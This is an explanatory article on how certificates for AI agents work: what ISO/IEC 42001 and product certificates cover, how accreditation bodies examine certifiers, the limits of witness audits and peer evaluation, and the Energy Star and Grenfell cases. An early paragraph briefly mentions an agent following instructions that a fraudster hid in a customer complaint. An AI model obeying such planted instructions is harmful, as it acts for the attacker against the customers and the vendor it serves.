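# Who certifies the certifiers of AI agents: accreditation, notified bodies and the worth of a certificate

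## What a certificate for an AI agent says, and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that works towards a goal by taking actions itself. A customer service agent may read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and correct the accounts, choosing each step as it goes. Companies that sell agents now show customers certificates, in which an outside organisation states that something about the company or its product meets a set of requirements. The worth of a certificate depends on what it covers and which organisation issued it.

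Buyers want such statements because they can rarely check an agent themselves. Its behavior depends on the underlying model, which often belongs to a different company, on the vendor's instructions to that model, and on the tools and data the customer connects to it. Vendors seldom let buyers inspect the model or the instructions. A buyer can run trials, but an agent that handles fifty refunds correctly may still get a later one wrong, or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a complaint. Deeper tests need specialists whom most buyers do not employ, and a vendor with two hundred customers could hardly host a separate audit for each. It is cheaper to have one outside examiner whose findings all the customers accept, provided they have some reason to trust the examiner.

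### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), standard 17000 of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, provides the vocabulary for certification. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, management system, person or organisation meets stated requirements. An assessment that ends in a refusal still counts as one.

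ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own product, either directly or through a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, a customer or a group acting for users checks the product. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the vendor and has no interest in the product as a user.

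Attestation is the step at which somebody decides that the demonstration has succeeded and issues a statement to that effect. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the official definition together with a note that buyers tend to miss: the statement does not of itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. A vendor's attestation about itself is a declaration. Certification is "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", in the wording that IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes from the standard. (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was until 2026 the world association of the bodies that accredit certifiers.)

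Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body formally finds that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated scope, meaning particular standards, sectors or systems. Companies receive certification from certifiers, so a vendor that calls itself "accredited" has usually confused the two.

### Four documents a vendor may show

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which it governs its work with AI. An agent cannot hold one, although Sendbird, which sells customer-service agents, announced its new certificate under the headline "Sendbird AI agent is ISO 42001 certified". The standard appeared in December 2023. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and requires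 them to set up, maintain and continually improve such a system. An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a vendor of voice agents, lists the groups, which range from AI policy and internal accountability through impact assessment, data and the life cycle of systems to dealings with suppliers and customers. The company records which controls it applies in a "statement of applicability", and the certifier's auditors check that the management system exists and that people follow it.

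An auditor may therefore find a sound procedure for testing agents before release, and evidence that staff use it, without ever testing an agent. The audit does not establish whether a given agent passed, or whether the test was hard enough to be meaningful. In principle, a company could document a serious risk, have the right manager accept it, ship the agent and keep its certificate. Certifiers know that readers easily mistake a certified management system for a certified product. The *Certificate* that the Danish company Auditdata holds for its AI management system states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Marketing departments are less careful. Jitterbit (2025) announced that its "AI-infused Harmony platform" had achieved the certification, although Sendbird correctly wrote under its headline that the company was the certified party.

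A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover its customers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, holds one, and its *ISO 42001 FAQs* state that the certificate covers the AWS management process for a list of services and that customers do not become certified by association. A vendor that builds an agent on those services has to earn its own certificate. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* distinguishes the standard, which concerns an organisation's practices, from the European Union's AI Act, which is aimed at individual AI systems.

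A product certificate comes closer to what the buyer wants, because the certifier examines the agent itself. The general standard for certifiers of products, processes and services is ISO/IEC 17065. The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certifiers, separated the two kinds of certificate in a pilot that IAF (2025) described. Assessors audited organisations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 on one track, and reviewed AI products and services along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065 on the other, using draft rules for evidence and sampling. The council then looked at how the management controls connected to the evidence about the products. Private schemes for agents have since appeared, including AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025.

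Even a good certificate for an AI agent covers only the version the certifier examined, with the tools and permissions it had at the time. This is a greater limitation for agents than for most goods. A kettle sold in a shop is the same as the one tested in the laboratory, but an agent becomes to some degree a different product when its vendor switches to a newer model, and changes again when a customer connects it to the payroll system.

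Certificates for people are a recent addition. On 18 August 2026 UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, accredited the training and certification company PECB under ISO/IEC 17024 to certify individuals as lead implementers and lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001. PECB (2026) says the company is the first in the world to hold this accreditation from UKAS. TRECCERT also claims to be first, based on its accreditation from ANAB, the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Such a certificate shows that a person has met the scheme's requirements for knowledge and experience. It does not show that the person has examined a vendor's agents or would have been free to report what was wrong with them. A vendor with three certified lead auditors on its payroll has qualified staff, but any assessment they make of the vendor is still a first-party one.

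The fourth document is an attestation report, usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls under the rules of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. (Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly than ISO does; in ISO's sense every certificate is an attestation too.) The report is long and may include exceptions, so the buyer has to read it. The firm's standing comes from its licence to practise accountancy, so accreditation bodies play no part. The same brand can offer both SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. According to a notice on A-LIGN's *ISO 42001* page, the licensed accounting firm is Price and Associates CPAs, trading as A-LIGN Assurance, while a separate company, A-LIGN Compliance and Security, Inc., does the other compliance work. A-LIGN Compliance and Security signs the ISO certificates. A SOC 2 report can give a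 buyer reasonable confidence that the vendor controls who may reach customer data, but it does not show whether an agent with authorised access will send the data to the wrong person.

### One certificate, traced upwards

Automation Anywhere, of San Jose, California, sells office automation software, including AI agents. In November 2025 it announced that it was among the first 100 companies in the world with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which it said "validates" its commitment to "ethical, transparent, and secure AI". A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), the document behind the announcement, makes a more modest claim and is more useful.

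The certificate, number AIMS-AU-102125, is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028, and A-LIGN monitors the company during that period. Its scope is the management system "supporting" the company's AI-based automation products. The scope lists "AI Agent based automation products", the company's own models and the models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It refers to products hosted in cloud environments that Automation Anywhere itself manages, so a customer who runs the software on its own servers would need to ask whether the certificate covers that use. A-LIGN also states on the certificate that it "shall in no way imply" certification of any product, process or service, inside the scope or outside it. Agents are therefore in the scope as products that the management system supports, and A-LIGN does not claim to have tested any of them.

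The company at the bottom of the chain must meet ISO/IEC 42001. Its certifier, A-LIGN, must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (the certificate misprints the number as "170201-1"). Since July 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has added requirements for audits of AI management systems because, according to ISO (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge of areas such as data quality and AI risk. IEC (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use the document as their criteria, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists it among the requirements for certifiers. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, so the programme ran for a year and a half before ISO/IEC 42006 existed.

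The certificate mentions an "accreditation mark" without naming the body that owns it. A-LIGN's *Quality Accreditation Matters* explains why the company chose ANAB for both information security and ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN is also accredited by UKAS, but UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the company, issued ten days after the certificate, covers only information security and privacy management, not AI. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for another certifier, TÜV UK, does include ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI (2026) reports holding accreditation for that standard from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditation body. An accredited certifier may still issue certificates outside the scope of any accreditation it holds. A buyer has only A-LIGN's own account linking this certificate to ANAB, and would need to check ANAB's records to confirm it.

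ANAB must in turn meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. ANAB's *International Recognition* page states that other accreditation bodies have assessed it against that standard, and that it has signed the recognition arrangement of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). Signatories agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Global ACI took over from IAF and its sister organisation for laboratories on 1 January 2026. IAF was therefore still at the top of the chain when A-LIGN signed the certificate, but Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) assures regulators that recognition of existing results continues without interruption.

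The top link is looser than the others. IAF distinguished a main scope, such as the certification of management systems in general, from sub-scopes for particular standards. It called certificates within a main scope "equally reliable" because the certifiers all follow the same standard. It called certificates within a sub-scope "equivalent" because the certified companies also follow the same standard. IAF's *Annex 1* lists the sub-scopes as of the end of 2024, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. It is also missing from the sub-scopes that ANAB lists for itself, on a page with items from July 2026. The Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies has moved sooner. APAC (2026) includes AI management systems among the group's recognised scopes as of September 2025. ANAB belongs to that group, but its own list of Asia-Pacific scopes does not include AI.

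Companies in the business interpret this gap in opposite ways. *The new Global ACI Accreditation is not available for all ISO Standards*, a blog post by the training company deGRANDSON, lists nine management standards with worldwide endorsement, omits ISO/IEC 42001, and concludes that accreditation for any standard not on that list has no international recognition. AWS, whose certifier ANAB also accredited, tells customers that the certificate is valid in every country with an IAF member. IAF's own distinction supports neither interpretation. ANAB's peers have vouched for the way it accredits certifiers of management systems, which gives an AI certificate some value, but according to ANAB's own list they have not specifically vouched for its work on ISO/IEC 42001. The gap could matter in a contract, because Global ACI recommends that purchasers include a clause requiring accreditation by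 a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope", and a supplier and a customer might disagree about whether the main scope is enough.

### Four grounds for trusting a certifier

A certifier can claim on four separate grounds that its judgment should be trusted, and it may be strong on one and have nothing to offer on another.

Competence is the ability to reach a correct finding. To certify AI agents competently, a certifier needs people who understand both auditing and the technology, and a method that would detect a bad agent. A certifier's own assurance that it is competent is of little use to a buyer who could not judge the agent, which is why accreditation exists. The Canadian account in IAF's newsletter warns against cheap unaccredited certificates because nobody independent has checked the certifier.

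ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another party, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. The difference matters in practice because a certifier may share no owner, director or staff with its client and still hope that the client passes, since the client pays and may return in three years. ISO/IEC's definitions also allow a certifier to be the scheme owner, the organisation that writes the rules of a certification programme and decides who may certify under it. The owner then profits from the popularity of rules that it also applies.

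Certifiers and accreditation bodies in this field have less state-conferred legal authority than their official-looking seals suggest. The British government appoints UKAS through a memorandum of understanding, as PECB explains, although UKAS operates independently. ANAB is a non-governmental subsidiary of a non-profit institute, according to A-LIGN. ISO/IEC accept that an accreditation body's authority may come from government, contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. A-LIGN's authority over Automation Anywhere is contractual, since A-LIGN owns the certificate and Automation Anywhere is bound by the accompanying agreement. By contrast, where European product law requires assessment by a notified body, which is a certifier designated by a member state, a vendor cannot simply use a certifier without that designation because its customers like it.

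The last ground is acceptance by those who rely on the certificate: buyers, insurers, regulators, and the registries that buyers consult. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, includes an entry for ISO/IEC 42001 in *Listings for Automation Anywhere*, part of its public register of vendors. Acceptance is the easiest ground to observe but the poorest guide to the other three, since a purchasing department may ask for a certificate mainly because its competitors do. But a certifier without acceptance has no influence, however able and honest its auditors are. Recognition arrangements exist to spread acceptance across borders. A buyer who copies Global ACI's clause into a contract agrees in advance to trust unfamiliar certifiers because unfamiliar accreditation bodies have accredited them.

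## How an accreditation body examines a certifier

An accreditation body examines a certifier much as a certifier examines a company. Its assessors read documents, visit the office, watch some of the work and recommend a decision on accreditation, which expires after a fixed period. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017), the standard for accreditation bodies, sets out the procedure. The assessors judge from a sample of the certifier's work whether it can audit properly, without repeating its audits.

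### What the certifier must satisfy

A certifier of management systems works to ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces much of that standard in its assessors' checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The certifier must have an enforceable contract with every client and remain responsible for its own decisions. It audits a new client in two stages, returns for surveillance in the first and second years, and recertifies in the third. Neither the certifier nor any company it controls may sell advice on management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, the accepted remedy is to wait two years before certifying that client.

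A certifier of products works to ISO/IEC 17065, which requires it to evaluate the product itself by testing, inspection or another method the scheme prescribes. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must then decide whether to certify the product. The certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, and any laboratory it uses must meet the separate standard for laboratories. Accreditation to certify products is separate from accreditation to certify management systems, so a certifier with an excellent record in auditing AI management systems may not be accredited to certify an agent.

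ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to those of 17021-1. BSI (2025), which publishes the standard in Britain and also sells certification, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in that description, but it also gives specific reasons for concern, namely that qualified auditors are scarce and that AI developers themselves provide many of the assurance services available in Britain.

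ISO's text requires each auditor to have a university-level education or its equivalent, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work with AI. The auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and, within the past five years, either ten days of auditing or three complete management system audits. The team as a whole must understand subjects such as machine learning, bias and data quality, but no single member has to know everything. The certifier must also define the expertise it needs for each client's technology and line of business. This rule matters most for agents, because an auditor could spend the required year on image recognition and learn little about an agent that issues refunds.

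An audit leader must have experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that when ISO published this requirement in July 2025, so ISO allows three information security audits to count instead until the end of 2027. Until then, the leader of an AI audit may have audited only information security. A buyer can reasonably ask the vendor who led its audit and what that person had audited before.

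The rules on consulting are stricter than those in 17021-1. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Its staff may lecture on public courses but may not train a client's employees in-house. They may not perform the client's internal audits either, and ISO expressly forbids doing so under the name "inspection" or "assessment". The certifier may hire individual outside auditors but may not outsource the audit to another company.

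A certifier may make a preliminary visit only to settle the scope of the audit and establish whether the client is ready. The visit may not lead to recommendations or shorten the audit that follows. DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* lists "readiness & gap assessments" alongside certification audits. An assessment that only tells a client it is not ready is within the rules, but if it explains how to close the gaps, DEKRA could not properly certify that client afterwards. The service list doesn't show which kind of assessment DEKRA provides, but an assessor should be able to tell from the client's file.

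An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 governs how long an audit must take. According to NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), the calculation depends on whether the client produces AI, develops or provides it, uses it, or combines these roles. The certifier may divide the time among its auditors but may not reduce the total, and it must add time to follow up each failure to meet a requirement. These rules help prevent certifiers from shortening audits to win business.

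Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors cannot do an adequate job without it, the audit cannot go ahead. This rule covers information that a client admits to withholding, but it is much less help when a client fails to mention an embarrassing test result.

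### The first accreditations for AI

Other accreditation bodies besides ANAB also started before ISO/IEC 42006 was finished. The Dutch body, RvA, had accredited BSI by December 2024 (BSI, 2024). *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft of the standard. Elias Rafoul, the council's vice-president for accreditation, said the pilot had produced enough evidence to set expectations for auditors' competence and for witness audits, "so services could start without waiting for the final text". The council then began moving MHM Advisory to the published version, and it assesses all later applicants against that version.

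Since the pilot, the council has expected auditors to look for an inventory of the client's AI systems, a record of where its data came from, and evidence that it controls the risks of models supplied by others, which is especially relevant to agents. The council also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that riskier uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as forestry and food safety already have. Without such criteria, two auditors can interpret the same requirement differently, and an assessor observing them has little basis for calling either one wrong.

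Accrediting against a draft was a defensible way to start, but the first certifiers obtained their accreditation while the accreditation bodies were still working out how to examine them. Britain took longer. In July 2024 UKAS had six applications for its pilot and was still deciding what its assessors needed to know, according to *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from BMTA, a British trade association for measurement and testing. BSI became the first certifier to pass about a year and a half later, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026).

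By autumn 2026 at least twelve certifiers held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according mostly to their own announcements. ANAB accredited six of them: A-LIGN, BSI, DQS (2026), DEKRA, Perry Johnson Registrars and ControlCase. UKAS also accredited BSI, along with TÜV UK, LRQA and ISOQAR. ISOQAR had taken part in the British pilot, and Manufacturing Chemist (2026) reported its accreditation in March. The Canadian council accredited MHM Advisory, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* refers to accreditation by Accredia, the Italian body. The twelfth is the American firm Aprio. O'Bannon (2026) announced its accreditation in July in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*. The true total is probably higher, because certifiers don't have to announce their accreditation.

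### Application, documents and the office assessment

The certifier applies for a scope, which under ISO/IEC 17011 must name the type of certification, the scheme, the standards and, where relevant, the industry sectors. NABCB has decided not to define any sectors for AI, so a certifier it accredits may audit a hospital software company and a call centre under the same accreditation. The buyer depends on the certifier to send auditors who understand the business.

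Next, ISO requires the accreditation body to check that it has competent assessors available and can finish the assessment in reasonable time. The body tells the certifier who will be on the team, and the certifier may object to a member if it gives reasons.

ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) is the most detailed public account of this process, although ANAB has since revised it. ANAB announces each application on its website and invites comments for 30 days. In September 2026, its list of applicants had four entries for ISO/IEC 42001: ARES International Certification of Taiwan, CBIZ Security & Compliance, TÜV SÜD America and ControlCase. ControlCase had applied in March 2025 and reports that its accreditation took effect on 13 August 2026, more than sixteen months later. It was still on the list when the list included an application dated 23 September, so an entry there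 does not prove that a certifier lacks accreditation.

The assessors first review the certifier's documents. On NABCB's form, the certifier notes where its manuals address each requirement, and the assessors mark each requirement yes or no and add comments. The assessors can tell from this whether the certifier has a rule on conflicts of interest, but not whether it follows that rule. If the documents are poor enough, the accreditation body may end the process here.

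At the office assessment, the team compares the rules with what the certifier's staff have done. Before a first assessment, ANAB expects at least one complete client file, from the application to a draft certificate, as well as a full internal audit and a management review. The assessors can use the file to check whether the audit was long enough, the auditors were qualified and the evidence supported the decision. ANAB may conduct the whole assessment by video link. Its manual defines "on-site" to include remote work, which readers of an assessment record might not expect.

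### Witness audits

Assessors also watch auditors at work, because a file shows only what the auditors wrote down, and they may have missed something. For an initial accreditation, ANAB observes both stages of a real audit, preferably at the same client, and sends as many assessors as the certifier sends auditors. If the client refuses to admit the assessors, the certifier must remove the ANAB symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. If the client changes certifiers to avoid the visit, the new certifier may not give it an ANAB-accredited certificate.

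The assessors only observe. They cannot question the client's staff to follow up their own suspicions, and they wait until a closing meeting with the auditors to classify any fault. If the auditors never ask to see a refund agent's logs, the assessors can record that the auditors should have asked, but they will not learn what the logs contained.

The number of witness audits is small compared with the number of audits a large certifier performs. Suppose a certifier conducts 500 audits a year, of which 10 are lax, and assessors watch 5 chosen at random. The chance that all five are sound is

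490/500 × 489/499 × 488/498 × 487/497 × 486/496 ≈ 0.904,

so the chance of seeing at least one lax audit is 9.6%, or about one in ten. An even chance would require 34 witness audits. Five a year for five years, with laxity unchanged, would give about 40%. ANAB's general minimum in the 2021 manual is annual witnessing for each standard, although the rule for a given standard may differ. With one witness audit a year, the chance in this example falls to 2%.

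Even these figures are too favourable, because auditors know when someone is watching them. ANAB schedules assessments about 120 days ahead, which gives a certifier time to choose its best people and prepare them. If half of the audits that would have been lax become careful under observation, the chance of seeing at least one lax audit in five witness audits drops to just under 5%, and the assessors must still recognise it as lax.

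Three things make the arithmetic less discouraging. First, assessors need not choose audits at random; at ANAB, the lead assessor selects which ones to witness and can pick those that look risky. Second, assessors can see evidence of lax audits in the files, such as an audit that took two days instead of six, without having watched them. Third, a witness audit tests knowledge better than diligence. A lazy auditor can work hard for three days while an assessor watches, but one who does not understand how an agent obtains its permissions still will not understand it.

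### Decision, surveillance and reassessment

The certifier must first deal with the faults the assessors found. ANAB calls a fault major if it casts significant doubt on the credibility of the certificates. For a major fault, the certifier has 30 days to explain the cause and submit a plan, and 60 days from the finding to show that it has carried out the plan. For a minor fault, the second limit is 90 days. A minor fault becomes major if the certifier misses the deadline.

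ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to leave the decision on whether to grant accreditation to people who did not carry out the assessment. At ANAB, a subcommittee decides, with access to every assessment report and the certifier's responses. This prevents assessors who have come to like the people they assessed from making the decision, but the subcommittee still depends on what those assessors noticed.

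Accreditation lasts at most five years. During that time ISO requires the accreditation body to assess part of the scope at least every two years, and to make site visits at least as often unless it can justify another method. ANAB's 2021 manual normally requires an office assessment every twelve months, in addition to the annual witnessing. *Chapter 3 Accreditation* (2024), a presentation by IAS, another American accreditation body, notes that the 2017 edition of the standard dropped the suggested timing for the first visit after accreditation. An accreditation body may make an extra visit after a complaint or a major change at the certifier.

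Before the five years end, the assessors must cover all the requirements again and the accreditation body must make a new decision. ANAB also normally assigns the certifier a new lead assessor then. Assessment reports are confidential under ISO/IEC 17011, so a buyer can learn that a certifier remains accredited but not what faults the assessors found, even major ones.

### Suspension and withdrawal

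An accreditation body that loses confidence in a certifier can suspend or withdraw all or part of the certifier's accreditation. At ANAB, a panel of three committee members normally hears the case. The certifier and ANAB's staff each have 30 minutes to speak, and the panel usually announces its decision within three days. A suspended certifier must continue surveillance of its existing clients but may not issue new accredited certificates. ANAB's 2021 manual limits suspension to six months unless the panel extends it. UKAS's *Sanctions* sets the usual limit at three months, or nine in exceptional circumstances.

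Withdrawal of accreditation affects the certifier's clients, who may have done nothing wrong. The certifier must notify them within 15 days, explain how to transfer to another certifier, and make every reasonable effort to withdraw their accredited certificates within 90 days. A buyer may therefore rely on a certificate for some weeks after the certifier has lost its accreditation.

Fraud leads to withdrawal more directly. ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to start the withdrawal process when it has evidence that a certifier behaved fraudulently or concealed information. Under ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information*, ANAB first suspends the certifier's accreditation for at least 30 days, and the certifier has ten business days to rebut the evidence. The certifier may appeal afterwards only on the ground that ANAB did not follow its own procedure.

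ANAB's public list of suspensions for management systems has eight entries, dating from March 2022 to October 2025. None concerns ISO/IEC 42001.

| Reason given | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 6 | 3 lifted, 3 ended in withdrawal |
| Financial | 1 | Withdrawal |
| "Conflicts in Ukraine" | 1 | Withdrawal |

No entry gives poor auditing as the reason, although the manual has a label for such cases, "nonconformance". ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* describes the listed certifiers as suspended "for not meeting the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1", which does not fit the reasons ANAB published.

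The list could reflect a healthy system, in which certifiers correct their faults within the deadlines and never reach a hearing, or one that rarely detects bad audits or rarely acts on them. Some entries marked "voluntary" may also involve disputes. Under the manual, a certifier can request suspension on conditions set by ANAB's staff, and the matter goes to the normal procedure only if the two sides cannot agree. A certifier facing a public finding against it would have good reason to make this request. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without the confidential assessment reports, so a clean record on the list is weak evidence that a certifier audits well.

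### Energy Star: approval without an examiner

The American Energy Star label marks products that use relatively little energy. Until 2010, manufacturers of most products could obtain it based on their own figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the process undercover and reported the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators invented four companies and submitted 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It rejected two, and the investigators received no answer about the other three. Real companies contacted two of the fictitious firms to ask about buying their products.

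GAO found that the programme failed because it did not verify manufacturers' energy data. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which were responsible for the programme, agreed that it relied on self-certification, but said that tests of products already on sale and competitors' willingness to report one another kept standards up. Neither safeguard would have stopped these products, because they were not on sale and no competitor had seen them.

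The agencies ended automatic approval in April 2010 and began requiring laboratory reports. From 2011 manufacturers needed tests from an accredited laboratory and a certificate from an accredited certifier recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency. This closed the gap GAO had found, because a laboratory cannot test a product that does not exist, such as GAO's alarm clock. GAO did not test how well accredited certifiers would handle a real manufacturer with something to hide.

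### Grenfell Tower: an accredited certifier and its accreditor

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, which burns readily. Their manufacturer, Arconic, held a certificate for them from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a UKAS-accredited certifier of construction products.

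The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous the panels were. In fire tests, they had performed much worse when folded into the "cassette" shape used on the tower than when riveted flat, and Arconic did not give the BBA those results. The BBA's certificate misled readers about the product's fire performance. The BBA told the inquiry that Arconic had withheld the data. The inquiry accepted that there had been concealment but did not accept it as an excuse, finding that manufacturers' dishonesty had succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent, did not follow its own checks and was too willing to accommodate its customers.

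UKAS was supposed to notice such weaknesses. The inquiry found that it had not always followed its own policies and that its assessments lacked rigour. Its assessors did not always pursue the failings they identified at the BBA. UKAS had also relied too heavily on the organisations it assessed to be candid.

This last criticism extends beyond one accreditation body's conduct in one case. The procedure in ISO/IEC 17011 relies on the certifier's files, which depend partly on what its clients choose to supply. If a manufacturer leaves out a bad test and the certifier does not ask about it, the file may still look complete to an assessor. A vendor of AI agents could omit a failed security test in the same way.

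To address this dependence, the inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over product certification, that every certificate include all the test results supporting it, and that manufacturers be required to disclose a product's full testing history. In February 2025 the British government agreed to create a single regulator but declined to let it test or certify products, arguing that this would give it a conflict of interest. That month the government also proposed closer oversight of the private organisations that do this work. Certification would therefore remain with bodies like the BBA, and much would still depend on how well UKAS examines them. Other accreditation bodies had peer-evaluated UKAS throughout the period.

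## Who checks the accreditation bodies, and where the chain ends

An accreditation body that wants other countries to accept its work must undergo peer evaluation every four years, in which a team from other accreditation bodies inspects it. UKAS stayed in the European recognition arrangement throughout the years of its failings over Grenfell, so a body can pass peer evaluation even when its assessments lack rigour.

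### How peer evaluation works

The team usually comes from one of six regional groups of accreditation bodies. Europe's group, the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), reports 47 members, 44 of which have signed its recognition arrangement (EA, 2026). ANAB has signed the arrangements of two groups, one for the Americas and one for Asia and the Pacific. All six groups follow common rules. The latest edition, IAF/ILAC (2025), came out in September 2025 and becomes mandatory in March 2027.

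A committee of the regional group appoints a team to evaluate the accreditation body, normally with one evaluator for each type of accreditation the body offers. The body assesses itself in writing and sends its documents to the team three months before the visit. The evaluators work for other accreditation bodies, and none may have worked for or advised this one in the previous three years. Every signatory must supply its fair share of evaluators, so the body's own staff may later evaluate the accreditation bodies its evaluators work for.

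The visit takes about a week. The evaluators read files, interview staff and check whether the assessors sent to each certifier understood its field. They also accompany the body's assessors on a real assessment. If the assessors are examining a certifier, IAF/ILAC advise the evaluators to watch only the part at the certifier's office. The evaluators do not normally attend a witness audit, where assessors watch the certifier audit a client. If the client is a vendor of AI agents, the evaluators therefore watch the assessors review the certifier's file on an audit of the management system that governs the agents.

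A regional group may leave out up to half of the types of accreditation when its evaluators observe an accreditation body's work, if the risks seem low and the evaluators watch each type at least once in any two consecutive evaluations. With a four-year cycle, about eight years can pass between two observations of the same type, although the evaluators must still sample its files at every evaluation.

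On the last day the team presents its findings. The accreditation body must correct each fault and explain its cause and extent. The team then makes a recommendation, a separate group reviews the report, and a council of the regional group decides. Neither the evaluators nor anyone from the evaluated body may take part in that decision. The council can approve the body, approve it with conditions such as an earlier return visit, postpone approval, suspend the body for up to six months, or withdraw its recognition. A suspended body may have to remove references to the arrangement from its accreditation documents and notify every certifier it has accredited. At the next evaluation, most of the team should be new.

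EA scheduled 21 evaluations for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June. Of these, six were regular re-evaluations, five concerned the accreditation of biobanks, and one was an extraordinary evaluation of the Montenegrin body. In the same half-year EA confirmed or extended the recognition of ten bodies, and it lists no suspensions. The evaluation reports are confidential. An evaluated body may ask for permission to show its report to particular parties, but a buyer has no right to see it.

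IAF/ILAC also give the evaluated body some influence over its evaluators' careers. To qualify as an evaluator, a trainee needs positive feedback from the body he or she helped to evaluate, as well as from senior colleagues. The same applies to promotion to deputy leader and leader. A committee reviews the reasons for any negative feedback, so one resentful body cannot end a career on its own, but an evaluator who wants to lead teams still has a reason not to antagonize the body being evaluated.

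The rules also may not require evaluators to check an accreditation body's work on AI. The Inter-American group, IAAC, describes an arrangement in which ISO/IEC 17021-1 is at level 3, extra rules for certifiers in one field are at level 4, and the standard that the client must meet is at level 5. This would put ISO/IEC 42006 at level 4 and ISO/IEC 42001 at level 5. Evaluators must watch an assessment that covers all of the level 3 standard but only part of levels 4 and 5, so watching the assessment of a quality management certifier could be enough. They must also sample files from the sub-scopes for which the accreditation body has signed. ANAB does not list AI among its sub-scopes, so a team could confirm its recognition without examining an AI file.

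Regional groups add fields one at a time. In EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026), members agreed to add four more level 4 standards to the European arrangement, including the one for certifiers of privacy management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 was not among them, though an earlier decision could have covered it.

### One arrangement since January 2026

IAF's sister organisation was ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, which dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies. In 2019 the two agreed to create a single organisation. According to *German Accreditation Advisory Board* (2025), a notice from Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, the merger failed because the members did not approve it unanimously, and its supporters founded a new organisation instead. This became Global ACI, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand in December 2024.

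Global ACI runs a single recognition arrangement that replaces the previous two. EA's *Global ACI Recognition* lists eleven scopes, from testing laboratories to biobanks, and 126 accreditation bodies as full members in January 2026. The regional groups still carry out the evaluations, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) explains. A buyer will notice little difference at first, since Global ACI expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to remain in use until 2029. NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), a notice from an Australian accreditation body, reports that nobody could yet use the new mark in August 2026 because trademark registrations were incomplete.

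The change of organisation led to an unusually open quarrel. DAkkS objected that European law requires accreditation bodies to be non-profit, but the new organisation's constitution allowed it to "engage in trade". It also objected that certifiers could become voting members and help write the rules for the bodies that supervise them. At a meeting in September 2025, 41 members of EA called for changes and threatened to reconsider their participation, according to DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* (2025). EA still decided at that meeting to apply for membership, but asked Global ACI to delete the phrase about trade and not to require members to break their own law (EA, 2025).

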